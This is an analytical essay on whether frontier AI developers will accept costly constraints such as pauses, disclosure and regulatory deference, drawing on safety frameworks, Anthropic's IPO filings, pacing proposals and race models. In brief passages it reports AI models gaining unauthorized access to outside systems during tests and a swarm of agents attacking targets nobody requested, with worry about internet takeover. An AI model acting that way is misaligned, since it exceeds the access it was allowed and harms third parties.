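# Will frontier AI developers accept costly constraints? A premise of AI plans and the evidence for it

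## The premise and how it can be tested

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers, governments and the developers themselves have published many plans for avoiding a catastrophe when very powerful AI arrives. Many of those plans rely on developers to accept limits they would not choose for commercial reasons. For instance, a developer may have to stop training a model or let outsiders see test results that would be valuable to a rival. Some planners give reasons why the companies would agree, while others assume they would.

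One plan is for developers to pause when tests show danger. A developer tests each new model and, if the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, holds it back until the safeguards are strong enough. Developers have written rules of this kind into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards each level of model capability requires. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has since dropped the promise to pause that early versions contained.

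Suppose a company's safety tests give a bad result. The company has already paid for the training run and rented the computers for the next one, and a rival is a few weeks from releasing something comparable. The safeguards might take three months, or a year. The company might wait because of conscience, fear of an accident, a law, or good reason to think that the rival is waiting too. The plan works only if one of these is strong enough at that point to make the company wait.

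In AI governance, a "theory of victory" is a desired end state for the AI transition together with a plausible strategy for reaching it. An enabling condition is something that must be true for a plan to work, whether or not the planners state it. Developers' willingness to accept costly constraints is an enabling condition of many theories of victory. Unlike some other conditions, such as how hard it is to make a superhuman system safe, it can already be checked against developers' track record.

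### What a constraint costs

A costly constraint is a limit that leaves a developer with less revenue, slower progress or a smaller lead than it would have had without the limit. So a company that shelves a model nobody wanted to buy has not accepted a costly constraint, even if it says it has.

The most expensive constraint is usually pausing or slowing down, which includes pacing: slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from about $11.6 billion the quarter before. If a pause on new models had held sales at the earlier level, Anthropic would have gone without about $5 billion that quarter. The true figure could be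 lower, because older models continue to win customers for a while, or higher, because customers leave for better ones. Customers do seem to leave quickly, since Mowshowitz considers 45% growth disappointing and links it to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models had slipped relative to the competition.

A developer that paused would still have to pay for its computing out of revenue that had stopped growing, though it could use some of the idle machines for safety research. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage at fairly short notice, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

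Sharing information does less to reduce a developer's revenue directly and more to weaken its position with rivals, regulators and the public. Details of training methods help rivals catch up, and journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers can use reports of accidents against the developer. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A competitor that had the same history but didn't disclose it would look like the safer supplier. Some plans go beyond published reports and call for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. This access does the developer little harm until the evaluator finds something bad, and then the developer no longer controls who knows about it.

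A developer that defers to a regulator gives up control over when it can release a model. The regulator may take months to decide, and may refuse. The harm to the developer depends heavily on whether its rivals must wait too. A rule that makes every developer wait for approval slows them all and leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged, but a company that volunteers to wait while its rivals release loses its lead.

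Investors and staff add to the pressure in all these cases, though nobody can measure it precisely. Investors have bought shares at prices that assume rapid growth, so a pause would cut the value of their holdings and make the next fundraising round harder. Developers also pay staff partly in shares, and researchers who want to work on the strongest models can move to whichever company is building them. Staff can also push in the other direction, because some joined for a company's safety promises and might quit if it broke them.

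### The developers and their commercial stakes

Most of the discussion is about five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, as did the chipmaker Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Chinese companies also train strong models and release many of them openly, which matters for any promise that depends on what rivals do.

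Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. It raised roughly $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Stan also reports a loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Much of that loss came from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss to the rise in Anthropic's share price, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors, and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year.

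OpenAI is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported that the company was in early talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, and by the end of that month Basu cited a reported figure of about $1.4 trillion. At the start of December, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. It now plans to list in 2027. A company in a difficult fundraising round has an obvious reason not to announce a pause.

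Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from their large advertising businesses. A delayed model would probably threaten them less than it would threaten Anthropic or OpenAI, but that does not make them more willing to delay one.

Anthropic's prospectus is the frankest statement so far of how these stakes bear on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a risk section that takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The company also wrote that its success depends in large part on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. A pause would interrupt what Mowshowitz reads as the core business plan, which is to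 use AI to build better AI faster. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Shareholders have limited power to forbid a costly constraint, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz points out that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. These arrangements would let Anthropic's leaders accept a costly constraint even if investors objected, but do not oblige them to accept one. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that the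 company has wide leeway in judging whether it is serving the public.

### Four levels of willingness

"Would developers accept this?" is too blunt a question, because the answer changes with the circumstances. A scale with four levels separates them:

1. The developer acts alone, at a cost to itself, whatever its rivals do.
2. The developer acts if its rivals do.
3. The developer does not act on its own account, but does not resist when a public authority compels it.
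4. The developer resists or evades. It may fight a rule through lobbying or in court, move the work out of the rule's reach, or break the rule in secret.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make or keep. Keeping it takes level 1 willingness when doing so is expensive and rivals have made no such promise. A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a constraint only if named rivals accept it too, and it belongs to level 2. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders, and it requires no more than level 3. Defection means refusing, dropping or secretly breaking a constraint that a plan relies on. It can happen at any level if the plan requires more willingness than the developer has.

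A company can be at different levels for different constraints. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, which puts it at level 2 for a pause. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, except that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which puts it at level 1 for that less burdensome measure.

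A plan that needs developers to act alone is more fragile than one that needs them only to obey the law. The main reason is that the levels are roughly nested. A company that would pause by itself would normally also pause when its rivals did, and would have little cause to fight a law requiring what it was doing already. The reverse does not hold, since plenty of companies obey laws whose requirements they would never have taken on unprompted. As far as the developers are concerned, then, a plan built on level 3 succeeds nearly everywhere that a plan built on level 1 succeeds, and in many other cases besides. (The nesting is not perfect. A developer might restrain itself and still oppose a law it considered badly drafted.)

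If one company racing ahead is enough to spoil the result, every developer has to comply, which is harder to achieve the more developers there are. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of keeping an expensive promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is about 33% (0.8^5). Real decisions are not independent, because one defection makes the next more likely and visible restraint may spread too, but the result still depends on the least willing company. Unilateral restraint also has to last through every new model, change of management and bad quarter, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

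Level 3 is still difficult. A plan that requires less of companies requires more of the state, which has to pass the rule, notice violations and punish them, possibly while the companies lobby against it. A rule in one country also doesn't bind developers in another. Unlike a promise, however, a government rule can deter defection with penalties.

### Cheap and costly evidence

Developers have said a lot about safety, but it is hard to know what to count as evidence. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's public mission comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as competition grew, including from open Chinese models that are likely to answer anything.

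The reasoning behind such a test is ordinary probability. An observation tells willing developers from unwilling ones only to the degree that the willing are more likely to produce it:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a willing developer does this ÷ chance that an unwilling one does)

A promise kept at great expense is better evidence that a developer will accept costly constraints than a promise that has only been made or one that cost nothing to keep. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an observer starts at 50% on whether a developer would bear real costs for safety, and the developer then signs a public statement. If willing companies sign such statements nine times in ten and unwilling companies eight times in ten, the observer should move only to about 53%. If the developer instead gives up a major customer over a safety principle, and willing companies would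 do so six times in ten and unwilling companies once in ten, the observer should move from 50% to about 86%.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that a developer will accept a costly constraint. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since divided over that designation. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. But the constraint limits how customers use its models, and the company could still start its next training run on schedule.

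OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to interpret. According to Basu, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". If OpenAI could have raised tens of billions of dollars from the public and chose not to for that reason, the delay is evidence that it accepted a costly constraint. If investors were already reluctant, as the slow private round in December suggests some were, waiting may have cost very little. Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", but *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that markets were not the reason. An outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

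Warnings about danger are weaker evidence than they seem because they may also be advertising. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products' power by talking about their risks. Securities law requires a company to list its risks before it sells shares, so the alarming passages in the prospectus are little evidence of what Anthropic would give up to reduce those risks. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the prospectus, which would make sense in a document for investors. A statement to regulators or worried employees could easily exaggerate that willingness.

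A promise that nobody has yet had to keep should count for little in either direction. If a developer promises to pause at some level of capability and no model has reached that level, the developer has not yet given anything up. Breaking a promise that required little sacrifice is strong evidence that a company is unwilling to accept constraints, because even a mildly willing company would have kept it. A company that breaks a ruinous commitment might still keep less demanding ones. A kept promise is likewise limited as evidence by the size of the sacrifice. For example, a developer that turned away a contract worth 1% of its revenue has not shown that it would give up its lead.

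## What published plans ask of developers

Plans for safe AI usually describe a series of steps toward a safer world, and in most of these plans one step is a developer's decision to pause, share information or defer. Some planners state openly that they rely on this decision. Others add a condition such as "if rivals do the same", or begin their account after the developer has already complied.

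### Desired end states

BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a reading list for an AI governance course, says Katzke and Bullock argued in 2024 for stating theories of victory openly. It lists three candidates: a moratorium, an AI Leviathan and defensive acceleration.

In a moratorium, governments agree to ban AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the ban by controlling the computing hardware that large training runs need. Researchers use the time to learn how to control stronger systems. Some supporters would start the ban only after a trigger, such as AI that can fully automate AI research. A developer would have to stop building stronger models, possibly for decades, which is the most expensive kind of pause. The theory treats a voluntary stop by every major company as implausible, so governments impose the ban without depending on developers' consent. Level 3 is therefore enough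 once the ban exists. Supporters expect companies to oppose the ban before it is imposed. There is also a risk of partial success, since a moratorium that slowed only the most cautious developers could be worse than none.

An AI Leviathan is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that is powerful enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. If one company builds it alone, that company doesn't have to slow down beforehand. Afterwards, it would have to use its enormous advantage to protect everyone instead of enriching itself, even though nobody could force it to. That is an extreme form of level 1. If several developers build the system together, each gives up its chance of winning alone, which takes level 2. The theory leaves open who should build the system and how to make it serve humanity as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the builder would cooperate.

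Defensive acceleration means developing protective uses of AI, such as better cybersecurity and defenses against engineered diseases, faster than harmful ones. Overall AI progress can continue if defense stays ahead. A developer would sometimes have to hold back a profitable product until defenses against its misuse existed, or move good researchers to protective work that earns less. The theory's original proponents do not expect profit-seeking companies to do this on their own, and want governments to fund defensive research and prohibit some offensive technologies. A developer sacrifices little when the government pays for the research, but the prohibitions need level 3.

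Planners also divide strategies by who would lead the transition. In one strategy, cooperative development, regulation and international agreements keep trustworthy developers ahead. Those developers use their lead to build AI that they can control, and the rest of society adopts it for defense before dangerous systems spread. The developers would have to use part of their lead for safety work and, in some versions, eventually give up their best product by handing their strongest systems to a government or another accountable body.

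How willing developers must be to accept constraints depends on how fast AI progresses and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and AI is easy to control, liability law and voluntary commitments may be enough. If control is moderately difficult, every frontier developer needs a strong safety culture and the government probably has to intervene. Supporters accept that the plan is at risk of failing if companies cut corners to compete, but argue that public pressure, market incentives and oversight can prevent this. The plan looks unworkable if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because the incentives to race or defect would be too strong.

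Under the strategic advantage plan, the United States or an alliance would nationalize the leading companies or direct them closely, then race to build controllable AI before anyone else. The winner would use its power to prevent others from building dangerous systems. Developers would not have to slow down, and some might welcome the money and protection, but they would have to give a government control of their most valuable asset. A law could compel them, so the plan needs level 3. Debate about the plan centers on arms races and concentrated power, and mostly leaves out whether the companies would comply.

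The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a wider survey. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine visions of how to get through the AI transition. It covers three dangers: AI systems seizing control, wars over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. According to BlueDot, the report sorts the visions by whether companies or governments are in control and whether development is centralized or distributed, then rates each on the three dangers and on feasibility.

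Delaney and colleagues can account for doubt about developers only in their feasibility rating. Their summary highlights uncertainty about the pace of AI progress and how far AI will change geopolitics, but not about developers' willingness. Yet that willingness matters differently across the two axes. If companies remain in control, much depends on their own restraint, which requires level 1 or 2. If governments take control, companies have to accept a bigger loss but need only level 3. Even the objective of better cybersecurity at AI developers, which Delaney and colleagues find desirable in almost every vision, costs companies money and slows their staff down.

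### Pausing by agreement

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 called coordinated pausing, which puts the decision to stop in the hands of the developers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed pause proposal. It works as follows:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
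3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to mitigate it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Stopping work and telling rivals about the problem both hurt the developer of the failed model. The third step is probably the hardest, when a rival has to stop because of another developer's test result. The rival's own model may have passed every test so far and may be weeks from release. The scheme also gives a reluctant developer a reason to test lightly, because a company that looks harder for danger will find it more often.

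Felstead describes several versions. In the purely voluntary one, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. This requires level 1. In another, the developers sign a formal agreement to pause together. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The formal agreement and the shared auditor require only level 2, because each company pauses knowing that its rivals must too.

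Anthropic's conditional offer to pause resembles the level 2 versions. Felstead quotes the company's reasoning that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. If the least cautious companies caught up during the pause, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic therefore wants several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

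American antitrust law is an obstacle to such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without hearing any justification for it. A coordinated pause looks like such a deal. Commitments, notification duties and penalties for defection would make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they would also prove that an agreement existed. A voluntary pause carries little legal risk because the developers haven't agreed to anything, but that also makes it weak.

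A safety defense might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A developer that sincerely wanted a joint pause might therefore stay out of one, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a developer that never wanted a pause and used the legal risk as an excuse.

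Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. With such a law, the plan would also need less willingness from developers, level 3 instead of level 2, but Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

### Pacing by inspection and law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a plan that mixes the first three levels. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar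 faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposes pacing. If this gained "even an extra year or two", researchers could use the time to study current models and reduce the risk by learning to align them better (make them reliably do what their developers intend). He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

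In one of the plan's three steps, "embedded evaluators", each company admits outside assessors who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has accepted this step on its own (level 1), and Amodei calls on governments to require it of the other companies (level 3). The rest of the plan depends on this step, because others need a way to check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so.

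Under "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is the costly step, and it needs level 2. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. He writes that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all the companies slowed down together, each could keep its position relative to its rivals, though it would still sell less than it otherwise might. If one refused, the others would lose the advantage he says they would keep. Amodei states the need for joint action but says less about why the least willing company would join.

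In the last step, "global coordination", democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Governments would carry out most of this step, and developers would only need to obey the resulting rules.

By November, Amodei had moved further toward binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation built on five principles. The first three would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and the fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole.

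The assessments, audits and evaluators mainly require a developer to share information. The speed limit requires a company that has built a much stronger model to pause before using it to help build the next one. The outline would also let the government block risky training, so developers would have to defer to it. As a law, the package needs level 3.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the speed limit, reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The wait he wants for everyone is roughly four to six times as long as the one the company has accepted alone. This gives a rough idea of how much more a developer may accept at level 3 than at level 1, even when its chief executive proposes the constraint.

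The November essay also contains a level 1 promise, in parentheses. Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no test for reaching that conclusion. Anthropic itself would have to reach it, and would have strong commercial reasons not to.

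### Assumptions about who takes part

Most of these plans focus more on what developers should do than on whether they will do it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found much the same emphasis in American policy proposals. It examined the reasons five proposals give for governing AI, what they would govern, who would do it and how. It then identified what would have to be true for each to succeed.

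OpenAI's *Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) relied mostly on OpenAI for oversight. Its own teams, a joint safety board with Microsoft and invited outside testers would assess the company's models. The other four plans gave governments the main oversight role. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups, would make companies prove they comply with rules at every stage and give outside auditors full access to their data. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by 24 scholars, proposed safety standards, mandatory reporting and licenses for sufficiently dangerous models.

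The remaining two plans came from legislators. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. It would also have required developers to submit annual compliance statements and to be able to shut a model down completely. A framework from four US senators would have required developers to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and to obtain a license before deploying it. The framework's text specified no consequences for developers that violated it.

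Narayanan and colleagues found that four of the five proposals assume that governments have enough technical talent. Four assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to do their work, and four assume that developers can turn general guidance into practice. All five assume that companies' disclosures about AI development are useful, and all five need information to pass between developers, users and the government.

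These findings are mostly about whether people and organizations are able to play their part. A competent auditor may still see nothing if the developer refuses access, and a developer that knows how to follow guidance may prefer not to. CSET does mention this problem, saying that governments need political will because companies may resist regulation and lobby against it. But its broader types of assumptions are facts, capacity, mechanisms and values, and an assumption about a company's motives doesn't clearly fit any of them. A proposal could fail because that assumption was false, even if all its other assumptions were true.

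OpenAI's proposal depends most heavily on the developer's motives because the company would largely oversee itself and could undo the arrangement. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have meant the proposal as a model for other firms. They also note that the team OpenAI charged with aligning superhuman AI has since disbanded.

Some planners try to avoid the problem by making participation cheap or even profitable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, so it would have a reason to join even if it were not public-spirited. But the value of that protection limits how strict the standards can be. If certification required a six-month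 pause, many developers would probably prefer to risk the lawsuits.

Amodei's proposed legislation would rule out a trade of this kind. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. Both terms would strengthen regulation but give a reluctant developer less reason to support the bill.

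*Radical Optionality* proposes a strategy for acting under uncertainty about how AI will develop. Its policy measures would place "only negligible burdens on AI companies", and taxpayers would cover most of the cost. These measures would hardly test developers' willingness to accept constraints. That test would come later, if a government decided to use one of the more burdensome options it had kept open.

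### The case for relying on developers

The best-known argument that developers will accept constraints is Amodei's "race to the top". As Amodei explains it, one company adopts a responsible practice and shows that a business can succeed with it, and market forces then push competitors to do the same. The phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice there. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk help society oversee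 the industry. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralized and mostly implicit.

This argument is plausible because it does not depend on rivals sharing Anthropic's values. A company short of good researchers may copy a safety practice just to hire them. The argument also gives a safety-minded company a reason to be at the frontier, since a leader has more influence over the rest. Amodei admits a tension here, because being ahead also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy.

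The mechanism should work best for practices that are cheap and visible. Suppose that publishing a detailed risk report costs a company $50 million a year and helps it hire 100 researchers, each worth an extra $1 million to it. The report then pays for itself twice over, and rivals would have a strong reason to copy it. A pause that cost $5 billion in lost sales would have to attract 5,000 such researchers to break even, and it might instead drive away those who want to work on the strongest models. (The $5 billion is roughly what one quarter without growth would cost Anthropic. The other figures are invented.) A practice that pays for itself is not a costly constraint, so the spread of good practices is little evidence of whether developers would accept a long pause.

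Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to lead the race to the top, and that this encourages other companies to run both races. If the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed. He likes the recruitment effect but suspects it can mislead other companies. Candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, and the companies they turn down then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

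Another reason to expect some cooperation is that a catastrophe would harm the developers' owners and staff along with everyone else, so each company may prefer that all of them be careful rather than race. Felstead quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the race as a collective action problem. On this view, developers mainly lack assurance that the others will comply, and a credible way to check compliance could reveal a good deal of level 2 willingness.

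Voluntary action can also start sooner than a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow compared with AI, noting that in four years models went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A company that adopts a safeguard now can provide some protection while legislators debate, and can learn which rules are workable. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps toward the legislation he wants.

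### The case for compulsion

Critics of this approach see the same commercial pressures and conclude that restraint cannot come from the companies themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can produce a race to the bottom. He argues that new technologies develop in whichever direction makes money, and that regulation works by changing what makes money. A company's good intentions do not change this, especially when it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

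Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summary of the same article, says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale in November. The sale alone is weak evidence, since a company that intended to accept constraints would still need capital. Karpf makes a stronger point about inspection. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Without such backing, an evaluator can report a problem but cannot order the company to fix it.

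*Zero Trust AI Governance* applies this distrust to the whole industry. In cybersecurity, "zero trust" means verifying every user of a network instead of assuming that some are safe. An AI developer would likewise have to show that it is following the rules, whatever its reputation. Such a plan works almost as well even if a company thought to be responsible turns out to be no better than the others.

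In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier developers write that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The employees ask the US government to support the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing. Their letter supports the view that level 1 is too much to rely on, but it doesn't show whether developers would agree among themselves if those tools existed.

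Amodei also wants binding rules for every frontier company, so he is now closer to these critics than the race to the top might suggest. They still disagree, largely about what companies' voluntary steps are worth before a law exists and how much influence companies should have over what the law says. Karpf would rather not trust Amodei with that influence, while Amodei thinks his company's example helps bring about good rules.

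Binding rules also need developers' cooperation. Regulators learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them, so even the strictest proposal CSET examined relies on disclosure. A developer could defeat a licensing system by hiding a dangerous test result, at least until someone found out. A binding rule therefore has to deter concealment as well as open refusal. Inspectors and whistleblower protections make concealment harder, and penalties make it riskier.

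### The plans compared

The table lists versions or steps of a plan separately when they need different levels of willingness from developers. The levels describe what the plan needs from developers once it is in operation, not whether they would support its adoption.

| Plan | Act required of developers | Level needed | How the plan treats the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global moratorium | Pause | 3 | States it; expects companies to resist |
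| AI Leviathan, one builder | Defer: use its power for everyone's safety | 1 | Leaves it out |
| AI Leviathan, joint project | Share, and give up the chance to win alone | 2 | Leaves it out |
| Defensive acceleration | Hold back some offensive technologies | 3; little sacrifice where government pays | States that profit-seeking companies will not do it unprompted |
| Cooperative development | Spend part of a lead on safety; possibly defer | 1 to 3, depending on conditions | States it, with hedges |
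| Strategic advantage | Defer to government control | 3 | Mostly leaves it out |
| Nine strategic visions | Varies with who controls development | 1 or 2 under company control; 3 under government control | Includes it only within feasibility |
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary | Pause and share test failures | 1 | Relies on public pressure |
| Coordinated pausing, agreement or shared auditor | Pause and share test failures | 2 | States it as a mutual commitment |
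| September essay, embedded evaluators | Share | 1 for Anthropic; 3 for others | States it |
| September essay, democratic coordination | Slow down together | 2, with government support | Hedges it |
| September essay, global coordination | Obey limits agreed by governments | 3 | Hedges it |
| November essay, five principles for legislation | Share, wait and defer | 3 | States it by asking for a law |
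| OpenAI's 2023 approach | Share and restrain its own releases | 1 | Leaves it out |
| Four other proposals in the CSET report | Share; in some cases defer or withhold a model | 3 | Assumes useful disclosure; relies mainly on government oversight |
| Opt-in certification | Meet private standards | None beyond self-interest, if the legal protection is worth the cost | Replaces it with a trade |
| *Radical Optionality* | Very little at first | None beyond accepting negligible burdens | Avoids it by charging taxpayers |

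## What race models and simulation games predict

Plans at level 2 depend on developers slowing down together. Economists and game theorists have tried to work out when self-interested developers would do so. They assume values for what each developer gains from speed and loses in a catastrophe, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Other researchers ask people to play the role of developers and observe what they choose.

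### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Recent papers on AI races still cite their model. It has three main quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
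- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

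Suppose that there are two teams, that both know how capable the other is, and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under s − d. The follower then wins and can expect a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − d > s(1 − e), or more simply s > d/e.

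The leader can maintain a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Above that level, the follower gains by cutting its own precautions to win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could win with safety of about 0.4, giving it an expected payoff of about 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from losing. With the same lead and enmity of only 0.2, the leader can take full precautions, because the follower expects 0.8 from the leader's success and could do no better by winning. If two teams are equally capable and have any enmity, neither takes precautions.

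This is discouraging for plans in which a careful developer gives up part of its lead for safety. In the model, a company that is only slightly ahead can't do much for safety without risking its lead, however much it cares about safety. Better relations help as much as a longer lead, since halving e has the same effect on d/e as doubling d.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows every team's. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Ignorance is safer because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Halving enmity in the two-team case with full information reduces the chance of disaster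 from 42% to 23%.

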